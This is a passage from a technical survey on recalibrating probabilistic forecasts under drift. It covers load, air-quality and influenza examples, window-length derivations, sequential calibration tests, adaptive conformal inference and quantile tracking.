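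The five results are all within 0.3 points of the 90% target, which is closer than one would expect. If the conformal intervals used the same six months as the isotonic map, chance would make each grid's coverage vary with a standard deviation of about half a point even if every hour were independent, and correlated errors within a day would increase that. Such close agreement is possible, but surprising enough that another group should repeat the test before an operator relies on it.

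### A frozen interval through a Delhi winter

The largest measured loss of coverage comes from air quality forecasting. *OmniST* (Vashishtha, 2026) forecasts fine-particle pollution 30 days ahead at 37 monitoring stations in Delhi, using a network trained on data from 2019 to 2022. In the drift experiment, Vashishtha calibrated 90% intervals on the first half of 2023 and evaluated them on the second half. The intervals extend above and below each forecast by the 90% quantile of the absolute errors in the calibration data, which isn't an isotonic correction.

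Vashishtha compared the frozen interval with three that changed over time. The first used a rolling window, recomputing its width from recent errors only. The second, adaptive conformal inference, lowered its target miss rate after each miss and raised it after each outcome the interval covered. The third combined the two methods.

| Method | Coverage, whole evaluation | Coverage, last third | Coverage before the last third (implied) | Average width (µg/m³) |
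|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 75.8% | 49.8% | 89% | 95 |
| Rolling window | 84.0% | 79.9% | 86% | 127 |
| Adaptive | 84.7% | 90.5% | 82% | 139 |
| Rolling and adaptive | 89.0% | 96.2% | 85% | 170 |

The fourth column is calculated from the two before it. If the last third of the year holds a third of the outcomes and had 49.8% coverage, the first two thirds must have averaged 89% to give 75.8% overall. The frozen interval was therefore very close to its target on average until late in the year, when it missed half of the outcomes.

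Vashishtha attributes the loss to seasonal drift, and the network's errors followed the seasons. In a separate accuracy test of the same network, the average error was 11 µg/m³ in July and August, but 57 in January, 70 in November and 51 in December. Over the five calibration months with published results, the average was 31, about half the average for November and December. The calibration half contained part of one winter, along with months of cleaner air. Calibrating on the previous November and December would probably have produced much wider intervals for the same months of 2023, even without updating the calibrator.

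The updated intervals did better than the frozen ones late in the year but worse before that. They probably did worse because recent errors were small during the summer, so the intervals narrowed and then lagged behind when pollution rose in October. The combined method came closest to 90% coverage overall, but it averaged 85% in the earlier part and 96% at the end, with intervals 78% wider than the frozen ones. An operator who bought reserve based on those intervals would be short in autumn and overspend in winter, even though the average coverage looks right.

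These numbers don't apply directly to a level map. The Delhi network produces only point forecasts, so the frozen interval was as wide in August as in November, whereas a level map's intervals widen in winter if the base forecaster's do. The 40-point loss is therefore evidence against fixed widths more than against fixed level maps.

### Influenza seasons

Influenza forecasts show a similar seasonal problem, with a correction that does use PIT values. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2021) covers 27 forecasters of influenza in the United States over nine seasons, from 2010–11 to 2018–19. Some forecasters predicted too little change from one week to the next, so outcomes usually fell high in their distributions before the seasonal peak and low after it. For such a forecaster, a map fitted on the weeks before the peak would shift forecasts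 upwards, which is the wrong direction for the weeks after it.

Rumack and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a separate correction for each week of the season. To correct a forecast for week 6, they used forecasts from weeks 3 to 9 of the other eight seasons in all 11 locations, up to 616 in total. The correction was a weighted mixture of a smoothed empirical PIT distribution, a two-parameter beta distribution, and no correction, which limits the damage when past errors are a poor guide. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The correction improved the average score of almost every forecaster for forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and of about three quarters of them for the start, timing and height of the seasonal peak.

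So the errors of a given week were similar enough from year to year for old data to help. But the experiment can't detect slow change, because the correction for each season used all the other seasons, including later ones. The correction for 2012–13, for example, drew on data from before and after that season, so a steady trend over the nine years would largely have averaged out.

### Errors that don't grow with age

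The five-year example in the previous section had coverage falling by two points every year, but real errors often don't change that steadily. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested three models that predict the probability of a click. Contrary to expectation, calibration error did not grow with the number of days since training for any model, from either of two starting dates. From the first date, all three models predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday, and too many on Wednesday. From the second, they shared no pattern. The bias on a given day also depended on the training data. For example, one model's overprediction on 29 October fell from 0.31 to 0.07 percentage points when the starting date changed.

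Recalibrating on recent data usually helped where a model was badly calibrated, but sometimes did harm. The tests lasted only a few days and covered click predictions, which have yes-or-no outcomes, so they can't rule out slow decay in load forecasts. But they show that a correction's age can be a poor predictor of its error.

Old data can be an advantage. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) compared conformal intervals calibrated on a recent window with intervals calibrated on the full history of a series. One step ahead, the rolling intervals' coverage was within one percentage point of the 90% target on all four datasets. The full-history intervals were slightly closer on electricity and on the WIG20, an index of Polish shares. When drift is slow, the noise from using fewer data reduces accuracy more than the bias from using old data.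 The balance changes at 22 steps ahead, where the bias from drift grows with the length of the calibration window. Full-history calibration differs from a frozen map because it keeps adding new outcomes, but it also retains every old one.

In one case during the pandemic, learning from past performance failed because the errors reversed. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) examined combinations of many teams' forecasts, including some that weighted each team by its past performance. In July 2021, one forecaster was alone in predicting rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best scores by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave receded, and within weeks it had the worst scores. The weighted combinations gave such forecasters more influence just as their performance dropped. These weights are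 not a calibration map, and the combinations kept updating them, but a level map can fail in the same way if a bias reverses soon after the calibration period. Refitting on the latest data won't help if each reversal comes before the next fit.

### What a direct test would need

Coverage can fall after calibration because of lasting drift, seasonal change, or a calibration set that was unrepresentative by chance. The Delhi experiment covers one year, so it can't separate lasting drift from seasonal change with certainty. The pretrained-model study compares calibration sets of equal size, but windows from one continuous stretch of time contain fewer independent situations than the same number of windows scattered over the whole period, so its results mix all three effects.

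To measure yearly coverage loss, a load forecaster would need at least a map fitted on a full year, which includes every season, and several full test years reported separately. If each day counts as one observation, the standard error is 1.6 points for one year's coverage and 2.2 points for the difference between two years. Debnath and Mia's two test years would therefore have been too few to detect a loss of two points a year, even if the paper had reported each year separately. With five test years, the standard error of the yearly trend falls to about 0.5 points, which is small enough to detect such a loss.

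An unrepresentative sample in the calibration year would shift coverage by the same amount in every test year, so it would not affect the trend. Measuring that error too would require fitting maps on different years and applying them to the same test years. The base forecaster would also have to stay unchanged throughout, because retraining it requires a new map. Few operators would keep a load model unchanged for five years, which may be why published figures are scarce.

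## Refitting the correction on recent data

A static map fails when the PIT distribution moves away from the one in the calibration data. The simplest remedy is to re-estimate the PIT distribution from newer outcomes. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, prove that the best map for any period is the distribution function of that period's own PIT values. A map fitted to a long history corrects the average error over that history, so it is wrong in every period that differs from the average. Wu and Griffin also show that the largest possible gain in log score (the logarithm of the density the forecast gave to the outcome) equals the divergence of the PIT values from uniformity. Refitting can therefore improve the log score only slightly when forecasts are already nearly calibrated.

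Each forecast gives only one PIT value, so an operator has to estimate today's PIT distribution from past forecasts. The main decision is how far back to look.

### Windows and fading weights

Sliding windows, expanding windows and fading weights all use the weighted empirical distribution function

Ĝ(p) = Σ wᵢ · 1{Zᵢ ≤ p} / Σ wᵢ

Here Zᵢ is the PIT value of past forecast i, wᵢ is its weight, and 1{Zᵢ ≤ p} is 1 if Zᵢ ≤ p and 0 otherwise. The corrected quantile is still F⁻¹(Ĝ⁻¹(τ)). A sliding window gives weight 1 to the latest n forecasts and 0 to older ones, while an expanding window gives weight 1 to every forecast since the start. Fading weights give each forecast λ times the weight of the one after it, where λ is a constant slightly below 1.

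Suppose the last four PIT values, newest first, were 0.97, 0.60, 0.93 and 0.30. With equal weights, the estimated coverage at the 0.95 level is 3/4. With λ = 0.5, which is far too low for practical use, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The estimate then falls to 0.875 / 1.875 = 47%, because the only miss is the newest outcome and has the largest weight.

An expanding window is the best choice if nothing drifts, because the noise in the fitted map keeps shrinking. Under steady drift, the map becomes more out of date every year. The average outcome in a five-year window is two and a half years old, so if coverage at some level drops by one point a year, the map is 2.5 points off. A static map from the start of the period would be about 5 points off.

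### The best window length

Suppose coverage at the level the map reads drifts by δ with each forecast. An outcome that is k forecasts old then misstates current coverage by kδ. The average age in a window of n forecasts is about n/2, so

bias = δn/2

If outcomes are independent, the variance of the estimated coverage is τ(1 − τ)/n. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

δ²n²/4 + τ(1 − τ)/n

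Setting the derivative to zero gives δ²n/2 = τ(1 − τ)/n², and therefore

best n = (2τ(1 − τ)/δ²)^(1/3)

For the 95% level and a drift of one percentage point per 1,000 forecasts, δ is 0.00001 and the best window is about 980 forecasts. The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Window (forecasts) | Bias (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Typical error (points) |
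|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.13 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| 980 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.11 |
| 4,000 | 2.00 | 0.34 | 2.03 |

A window half or twice the best length adds only 0.2 to 0.3 points to the error, so a rough guess at δ is good enough. The error also grows more slowly than the drift rate. When drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the typical error doubles.

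The same exponent appears in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, which calibrates intervals on the latest forecast errors. For a series of T observations with drift per step proportional to 1/T, the formula above gives a best window proportional to T^(2/3) and an error proportional to T^(−1/3). The paper proves these rates and shows that no method can achieve a better rate for all series of this kind. On six real series and 93 from the M4 forecasting competition, calibrating on the recent window gave a better Winkler score than using the full history in 86% of comparisons, with a median improvement of 12.3%.

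Under steady drift, weights that shrink by a factor of λ with each new forecast have no advantage over a sliding window. They are equivalent to about 2/(1 − λ) equally weighted forecasts, and their average age is about 1/(1 − λ), half that number, as in a sliding window. With λ = 0.998, they match a window of 1,000 forecasts. Weights that fall in a straight line to zero are optimal, but they lower the typical error by only 4%.

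After an abrupt change, the remaining coverage gap is roughly proportional to the share of the map's weight that is still on data from before the change. After 500 new forecasts, that share is 50% for a sliding window of 1,000 and 37% for the matching fading weights. After 1,000, it is zero for the window and 14% for the fading weights. Fading weights also avoid the jump in the map on the day an old heatwave drops out of the window.

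### Correlated errors, extreme levels and late outcomes

If load errors are so closely correlated that each day counts as one observation, the variance is 24 times as large. The best window and the typical error both grow by a factor of the cube root of 24, about 2.9. The best window goes from 980 hours to 2,800, or four months, and the typical error rises to 2.5 points.

*Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2018) also uses longer rolling windows for longer lead times: 40 days for forecasts one day ahead, 60 for two days, 100 for five and 200 for ten. Part of the reason is probably that ten-day forecasts issued on successive days miss much of the same weather, so their errors are correlated and each new outcome adds little information.

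At extreme levels, few outcomes in the window are informative about the tail. With the same drift, the best window for the 99% quantile is about 580 forecasts. Only about six of those outcomes would lie above the quantile, and the typical error would be 0.5 points, half the target miss rate. If the drift is instead proportional to the miss rate, at 0.2 points per 1,000 forecasts, the best window is 1,700. An operator could use a different window for each level, but the estimated coverages might then no longer rise with the level. In that case, isotonic regression, which normally returns its input unchanged in this setting, would change the estimates to restore their order.

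Outcomes also arrive late. If the newest usable outcome is d forecasts old, the bias becomes δ(d + n/2). For a day-ahead forecast, d is about 24, which adds only 0.02 points in the example. If final meter readings took a month, the best window would shrink to about 670 hours and the typical error would rise from 0.85 to 1.35 points.

### Why long histories often win

One point per 1,000 hours is almost nine points a year, much faster than in the earlier five-year example, where the 95% quantile lost about one point a year. At the slower rate, the best window is about 4,200 hours if the hours are independent and 500 days if each day counts as one observation. A window of 4,200 hours covers only half the year, so seasonal differences in the errors could easily outweigh the one-point drift.

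Weather services have compared short and long training periods most thoroughly. *Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) compares ways of fitting a correction to the mean and spread of temperature forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. The standard method refits every day on the latest 40 days. A second method adds the 81 days centred on the same date in each of up to four earlier years. A third fits one model to four years of data, with coefficients that vary smoothly with the date, and then leaves it unchanged for one or two years. Both multi-year methods had a median CRPS about 3 to 5% better than the 40-day window. The short window's coefficients jumped from week to week, while the others followed a stable seasonal cycle.

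The study also covered an abrupt change in March 2016, when the European weather centre, ECMWF, refined the horizontal resolution of its forecast model and so altered how the model represented terrain. At stations in the plains and foothills, the multi-year methods still performed better, even when all their initial training data came from before the change. At Alpine stations they lost their advantage at first, but regained it once the training data included forecasts from both versions. Lang and colleagues conclude that reducing noise mattered more than adapting quickly, though they note that another model change might give a different result.

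Their correction has only four coefficients, or a few more with the seasonal terms. More flexible methods need still more data. For rainfall, *Isotonic Distributional Regression* found that a rolling window of 720 days was close to optimal for two parametric methods. The isotonic method used all the data available, about 2,500 to 3,000 days at three of the four stations. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) describes long static training periods as common in operational use.

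A long history and a short window can also be used together. *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2021) fits a detailed correction for wind forecasts on at least a year of data, then applies a simpler correction, refitted on the latest 40 days, to the result. The equivalent for load would be a level map for each season, estimated from several years, followed by a pooled map fitted on recent weeks. The second map would need to remove only the drift that the first had not captured.

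### Choosing a window without hindsight

Long histories work less well for electricity prices. *LASSO Principal Component Averaging* (2022) tested windows of different lengths for point forecasts in four markets from June 2017 to December 2019. Longer windows gave worse forecasts on the European exchange EPEX, but other markets showed different patterns. The paper concludes that nobody can pick the best length in advance. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026), a study of risk control for language models, found that the shortest window was best on simulated streams and the longest was best on a dataset of toxic text. Its own rule, which weights data by estimated drift instead of fixing a window, ranked near the middle of six methods but always beat the worst window.

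An operator can at least test several window lengths on past data. The rolling-origin paper recommends trying lengths from 0.1 to 4 times T^(2/3) and comparing their Winkler scores on data not used in the fit. Coverage alone is a poor guide because it may not reveal that a window is too long. In the simulations of *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), windows that were too short missed the nominal coverage, while windows that were too long mostly produced wider intervals than necessary.

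Averaging over windows of different lengths avoids having to choose one. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* refitted its corrections every day on the latest 28, 56, 91 and 182 days and averaged the four distributions. For its simplest benchmark, which assumes normally distributed errors around a recent price, averaging lowered the CRPS by 1 to 5% compared with the 182-day window alone, in all four test periods in both Germany and Spain. It lowered the pinball loss in the outer 20 percentiles by 3 to 11%, so the benefit was largest in the tails, where a reserve buyer needs it. Of the three corrections in the study, isotonic distributional regression varied most from one window to another, which is another sign that flexible fits need more data.

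A longer calibration period can also leave the base forecaster without some of the newest training data. The usual advice is to reserve about a quarter of the data for calibration, but *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024) reports its main results with half. According to the paper, the correction for French prices changed so much that it needed a large calibration set, but an even larger one would have left the forecaster out of date.

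### A window matched to the workload

An operator can choose past outcomes by how similar their conditions were to the present, as well as by how recent they are. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* does this for the power drawn by a cluster of 448 graphics processors at MIT. In mid-May 2021, the average number of processors in use rose from about 250 to 350. Most of the training data came from before the rise, and all of the test data came from August and September. LightGBM therefore learned the spread of its errors largely from a period of lower use, and its 90% intervals were too narrow.

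The study assigns each forecast to one of four workload regimes, using only information available at the time. The regime is "low" if fewer than a quarter of the processors are in use. Otherwise it is "calm", "active" or "volatile" according to how much the power changed in the previous hour, and a long queue of waiting jobs also makes it volatile. The correction then works as follows:

1. For each level and horizon, collect the errors y − q(τ) from the previous 14 days, using only forecasts from the current regime whose outcomes have already arrived.
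2. If there are fewer than 200 such errors, use all errors from the 14 days, whatever the regime.
3. Add the τ-quantile of these errors to the new forecast quantile, then sort the corrected quantiles so that they don't cross.

The study refreshed the corrections every hour. The table shows the coverage of LightGBM's 90% intervals over all test forecasts and in the worst of the four regimes.

| Forecast | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst regime, before | Worst regime, after |
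|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour ahead, 5-minute steps | 82.4% | 87.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% |
| 4 hours ahead, 15-minute steps | 73.9% | 87.9% | 59.3% | 71.3% |
| 24 hours ahead, hourly steps | 63.4% | 87.3% | 57.3% | 82.2% |

The gain comes mainly from using recent data. On the 5-minute task, a 14-day window that ignored regimes covered 93.9% of outcomes in calm periods, 89.5% in active ones and 87.3% in volatile ones. Matching by regime changed these to 88.4%, 88.4% and 88.0%. Coverage became more even, but volatile periods, where shortfalls are most likely, improved by less than one percentage point. Since these three regimes all reached about 88%, the worst figure of 77.2% must belong to the low regime. That regime makes up 3% of test forecasts, or about 120 in an average 14-day window, so the method often has to use errors from busier periods.

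Regime matching can hardly have operated on the hourly task. A 14-day window contains only 336 hourly forecasts, and even the volatile regime, which covers half of the test period, supplies about 168 of them on average, so the method would usually fall back to the whole window.

The correction was also unnecessary for a good forecaster. The study's neural network takes the previous 24 hours of activity as input, and its day-ahead intervals already covered 87.6% of outcomes. The correction raised coverage to 87.8%, but it widened the intervals from 10.9 to 12.6 kW and worsened the CRPS from 1.46 to 1.54 kW.

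Like conformalized quantile regression, the method adds a fixed number of kilowatts to each quantile, so it can't widen uncertain forecasts more than confident ones, which a level map can do. If errors are normal and 25% wider than stated, a level map raises the 95% quantile by 0.5 kW in a calm forecast, where it is 2 kW above the median, and by 2 kW in a volatile forecast, where it is 8 kW above. Matching by regime recovers some of that difference, because calm and volatile periods get separate shifts. An operator could apply the same matching to a level map by giving weight 1 to recent PIT values from the current regime and 0 to the rest.

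### Telling decay from chance

Daily refitting takes little computing time. In the price study, four and a half years of daily isotonic fits on four windows took 15 to 20 seconds on a server. But each refit replaces a map whose past performance is known with an untested one, and adds new sampling noise. An operator may therefore prefer to refit only when there is evidence that the current map has failed.

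The obvious check compares recent coverage with the nominal level. Suppose a 95% quantile covered 91% of the 720 hours in a month. If the hours were independent, the standard error would be 0.8 points, and coverage would be almost five standard errors below target. If each day counts as one observation, the standard error is 4.0 points, and coverage is only one standard error below target. An operator can estimate the actual standard error from the variation in daily coverage. Checking coverage at only one level can miss changes elsewhere in the distribution.

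A test of PIT uniformity covers all levels at once. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects uniformity, at the 5% significance level, when the largest gap between the reliability curve and the diagonal exceeds about 1.36/√n. For 720 independent hours that is 5.1 points, so the test would miss the four-point failure at the 95% level. It detects a general shift, such as a bias that moves the median, better than a fault in the tails. With 30 effective observations, the threshold is 25 points, which makes the test almost useless. Errors of opposite sign in different hours can cancel in either check.

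Both checks also assume that the operator runs them only once. With a 5% false alarm rate and one test a month, a perfectly calibrated map has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. The false alarm rate is even higher if the operator watches a running total and stops when it looks bad.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Sequential tests keep their false alarm rate no matter how often someone checks the results. Many use e-values, which are non-negative numbers with an expected value of at most 1 if the forecast is calibrated, so a large value is evidence of miscalibration. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses e-values to test whether PIT values are uniform.

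Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, present a test for a single quantile as a betting game. An auditor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each outcome, the auditor chooses a bet b, which is positive if coverage seems too high and negative if it seems too low. The wealth is then multiplied by

1 + b · (1{y ≤ q} − τ)

If the quantile is calibrated, this factor averages 1 whatever the bet, so no strategy can make money on average. An auditor who checks the wealth after every outcome and raises the alarm when it reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

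Suppose a 95% quantile now covers only 90% of outcomes. With b = −1.05, the wealth doubles after each miss and shrinks by 5.3% after each covered outcome. It then grows by about 2.1% per forecast on average and reaches 20 after about 145 forecasts. If coverage has fallen only to 93%, reaching 20 takes about 800 forecasts even with the best bet. These figures assume the auditor knows how far coverage has fallen. In practice the auditor learns the bet from the data, which takes longer.

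The game assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast, but the operator issues 24 day-ahead load forecasts together. An unforeseen heatwave can then cause a run of misses that an hourly bettor would wrongly count as strong evidence. A safer version keeps a separate account for each hour of the day, bets once a day in each, and averages the 24 accounts. Detection then takes closer to 145 days than 145 hours because a day of load contains little independent evidence.

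Years of good performance can also delay the detection of a new fault. With the fixed bet above, the wealth shrinks by about 1.7% per forecast while the map works. After 1,000 calibrated forecasts, it is so low that the alarm would take about 950 forecasts to sound instead of 145. Bets that adapt to the data reduce this problem by shrinking towards zero while the map works. Restarting the account regularly also helps, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), on monitoring updates to machine learning models, compared confidence intervals that accumulate all data with intervals that restart every 2,000 points. Under smooth drift, the accumulating intervals missed their target 6.3% of the time and the restarting intervals 0.01%. Under sudden bursts of drift, the rates were 15.6% and 6.5%, because some bursts were shorter than the window.

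An auditor who sees only past hits and misses can't detect faults that cancel out. Antonov and colleagues let the auditor's bets depend on features known in advance, such as the day of the week. They tested Chronos-2's sales forecasts for 1,115 German drugstores. At the middle quantile levels, auditors who ignored the features rarely raised an alarm, while those who knew about promotions or Saturdays raised one far more often. With perfectly calibrated simulated forecasts, the alarm rate stayed near 5%. For load, the natural features are temperature, hour and holiday. Such an alarm doesn't prove that anything has changed, because the fault may have been there from the start. Refitting one pooled map won't remove the fault.

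After an alarm, the operator has to decide which data to refit on. *SPACE* (2026) takes the latest errors as a sample of the current regime and extends the calibration window backwards, block by block, until a test detects that the older errors follow a different distribution. If the alarm came 145 forecasts after an abrupt change, a map refitted on those forecasts has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points at the 95% level, even if the errors are independent. Those forecasts also tend to overstate the fault, because the alarm sounds when misses happen to cluster. It is therefore sensible to blend the new map with the old one at first and reduce the old one's weight as outcomes accumulate.

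## Correcting the quantiles after every outcome

A map refitted on a window of PIT values reflects the base forecaster's recent errors. The refit doesn't account for whether the corrected quantiles covered the outcomes, so it doesn't directly correct a map that keeps missing in one direction. Online recalibration adds this feedback. After each outcome, the operator raises the next quantile a little if the issued one didn't cover the outcome, and lowers it by much less if it did. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the probability level requested from the calibrator, while the quantile tracker adjusts the quantile directly in megawatts.

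### Moving the requested level

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from the idea that a miscalibrated forecaster usually has some other level that gives the right coverage. If the 95% quantile covers only 90% of outcomes, the 98% quantile may cover 95%. Adaptive conformal inference finds that level by trial and error. Let r be the requested level, which starts at τ. After each outcome,

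new r = r + γ · (τ − c)

Here c is 1 if the outcome fell at or below the issued quantile and 0 if it fell above, and γ is the step size. With τ = 0.95 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use, a miss raises r by 0.00475 and a covered outcome lowers it by 0.00025. One miss and 19 covered outcomes cancel, so r stays level only when coverage is 95%.

The operator can keep the isotonic map G frozen and issue F⁻¹(G⁻¹(r)), using the adjusted level r in place of τ. In the running example, the forecaster states a spread of 1 GW but its errors have a spread of 1.25 GW, so the map puts the corrected 95% quantile 2.06 GW above the median. After one miss, the operator requests the 95.475% quantile, which is about 60 MW higher. A covered hour lowers it by about 3 MW. If the error spread then grows to 1.6 GW, r settles near 0.982, where the frozen map gives the correct value of 2.63 GW above the median.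 In an hour when the forecaster states twice the usual spread, the same miss raises the quantile by 120 MW instead of 60 MW, so the correction keeps the forecaster's information about which hours are uncertain.

Gibbs and Candès's coverage proof needs only two properties of the calibrator. First, a higher requested level r must never give a lower quantile, which holds for any isotonic map. Second, the quantile must be infinite when r is above 1 and minus infinity when r is below 0. Standard isotonic software breaks the second condition because it returns the top quantile of the grid for any request beyond its last point. Misses could then continue indefinitely, with r rising and the forecast unchanged.

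With γ = 0.005, eleven misses in a row raise r from 0.95 to just above 1, which makes the quantile infinite. Limiting r to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 avoids this, but *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026), which limits r this way, notes that the standard argument for long-run coverage no longer applies. For a grid, it is better to replace the infinite quantile with a load that the network physically can't exceed. The proof still holds because it only requires that this quantile always cover the outcome.

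Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. The comparison method kept the level fixed and computed its 90% intervals from the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. Even with this rolling window, its coverage, averaged over two years at a time, strayed far from 90% for at least four stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Adjusting the level kept coverage on those four within the range expected from chance alone, and also did well on the other eight. It worked much less well when Gibbs and Candès did not divide the errors by the predicted volatility. PIT values already include this scaling, which is a reason to apply the method on top of a level map.

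### Moving the quantile itself

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, drop the calibrator and adjust the forecast value. Their quantile tracker adds an offset θ to the base quantile and updates it after each outcome:

new θ = θ + η · (τ − c)

The step η is now in megawatts. With τ = 0.95 and η = 20 MW, each miss raises the quantile by 0.95 × 20 = 19 MW and each covered hour lowers it by 0.05 × 20 = 1 MW. Suppose the offset starts at zero, load exceeds the quantile in the first hour, and the next five hours are covered. The offset is then 19 − 5 = 14 MW, which raises a base quantile of 98 GW to 98.014 GW.

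The tracker moves the quantile in the direction that would have reduced the latest pinball loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of that loss. The size of the slope is τ when the outcome lies above the quantile and 1 − τ when it lies below. This is gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, applied to a single number.

Adaptive conformal inference is a special case of quantile tracking in which the tracked outcome is the level at which the calibrator's quantile would just have covered the load. By contrast, a tracker that works in megawatts adds the same amount to every forecast, whether or not the forecaster was confident, but it never issues an infinite quantile. The base quantile can come from a static level map, which corrects the shape of the forecast while the tracker adjusts for drift.

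### Why long-run coverage comes out right

Adding up the tracker's updates over T forecasts gives

final θ − initial θ = η · (τT − number of covered outcomes)

Dividing by ηT gives

τ − coverage = (final θ − initial θ) / (ηT)

The average coverage error exactly equals the net movement of the offset divided by the product of the step size η and the number of forecasts T. For a year of hourly forecasts with a 20 MW step, ηT is 20 × 8,760 = 175,200 MW. A 2,000 MW rise in the offset over that year means coverage was 1.1 percentage points too low, and an equal fall means it was 1.1 points too high.

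The guarantee then needs only a limit on how far the offset can move. Suppose load never differs from the base quantile by more than R. Once the offset reaches R, every outcome is covered and the offset has to fall, so it can never exceed R + η. The same argument applies below. For an offset that starts at zero,

|coverage − τ| ≤ (R + η) / (ηT)

With R = 5 GW, the limit is 2.9 points after one year and 0.3 after ten. The derivation uses no probabilities, so the limit holds whether the drift is gradual, abrupt or seasonal, and the operator doesn't have to know R. The guarantee covers only the long-run average. Over a single week, 2,000 MW of movement would allow an error of 60 points.

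The same sum applies to r in adaptive conformal inference. Whenever r leaves the range from 0 to 1, the next update moves it back toward that range, so r always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, even if the errors are unbounded. For τ = 0.95 and γ = 0.005, Gibbs and Candès's limit on the gap between average coverage and τ is 2.2 percentage points after a year of hourly forecasts.

### The size of the step

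Large steps look better in the formula because η is in the denominator, but they also make the quantile jump. The table shows this trade-off for the running example, with an error spread of 1.25 GW, after a new data centre suddenly leaves the 95% quantile 800 MW too low. The figures assume independent errors and outcomes that arrive within the hour. The wobble is the standard deviation of the quantile around its correct value after the quantile has settled.

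| Step | After a miss | After a covered hour | Time to recover half of the 800 MW | Wobble | Coverage error from 2,000 MW of movement in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | +4.75 MW | −0.25 MW | 49 days | 38 MW | 4.6 points |
| 20 MW | +19 MW | −1 MW | 12 days | 76 MW | 1.1 points |
| 100 MW | +95 MW | −5 MW | 2.5 days | 170 MW | 0.2 points |

A step five times larger makes recovery five times faster but only slightly more than doubles the wobble. Real load errors make the wobble worse. If all the errors within a day are in the same direction, the 20 MW step has a wobble of about 370 MW instead of 76 MW.

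The step size plays the same role as the length of a sliding window. Suppose the correct level drifts by δ with each forecast. The request r can keep up only if its average move per forecast is also δ, and that average move is γ times the coverage gap. The gap therefore settles at δ/γ. Random hits and misses add a variance of about γτ(1 − τ)/2, so the mean squared error is

δ²/γ² + γτ(1 − τ)/2

The typical error is smallest at a step size of γ = (4δ²/(τ(1 − τ)))^(1/3). For the 95% level and a drift of one point per 1,000 forecasts, the best step is 0.002 and the typical error is 0.85 points, the same as for the best sliding window of 980 forecasts. A step of γ behaves like a window of about 2/γ forecasts, so the usual 0.005 corresponds to 400. Under steady drift, correcting the quantiles after every outcome is therefore no more accurate than using a well-chosen window. Its advantage is that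 the coverage errors must cancel in the long run, even when the drift isn't steady and the window would have been badly chosen.

Gibbs and Candès use an upper bound on the error when the system switches at random between regimes to derive a different rule for the step size γ. The bound is smallest at γ = √(2δ), which is 0.0045 for the same drift. They chose 0.005 in their experiments because it kept the levels fairly stable while still letting them adapt. Much smaller steps left the level almost fixed.

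### Choosing and combining step sizes

An operator doesn't know δ in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues scale the tracker's step to recent errors, usually setting it to a tenth of the largest error score in a trailing window. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes a version that uses the range between the largest and smallest recent scores. Scaling matters because a 20 MW step suits a forecaster with errors of about 1 GW but is far too small for one with errors of 20 GW. The operator still has to choose a multiplier. *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compared multipliers of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for several online methods. Large steps gave overly cautious intervals with every method, and at 1 the paper's own method lost its coverage guarantee and gave extremely wide intervals. If recent errors ranged from −3 to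 3 GW, one miss with a multiplier of 1 would raise the 95% quantile by 5.7 GW.

Steps can also shrink with time. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) describes SF-OGD, which divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared updates. The method adjusts to the scale of the updates but still needs an overall step size. Because the sum only grows, the steps shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts, so after a year of hourly forecasts they are about 94 times smaller than at the start. The corrections then fluctuate less while the system is stable but respond slowly when it changes. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) shows that a family of shrinking steps keeps a coverage guarantee for any sequence of outcomes, though a truncated form of ordinary conformal prediction has the same guarantee and does better by the paper's measure.

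Running several step sizes at once avoids having to choose one. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) describes AgACI and DtACI, which run several copies of adaptive conformal inference with different step sizes and combine their levels. DtACI's loss provably stays close to that of the best single step size in hindsight. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), proves bounds on coverage over short periods. These bounds adjust to the amount of drift without requiring that amount as an input. Gibbs and Candès's first paper required the amount of drift to be known and assumed that nobody retrained the forecaster.

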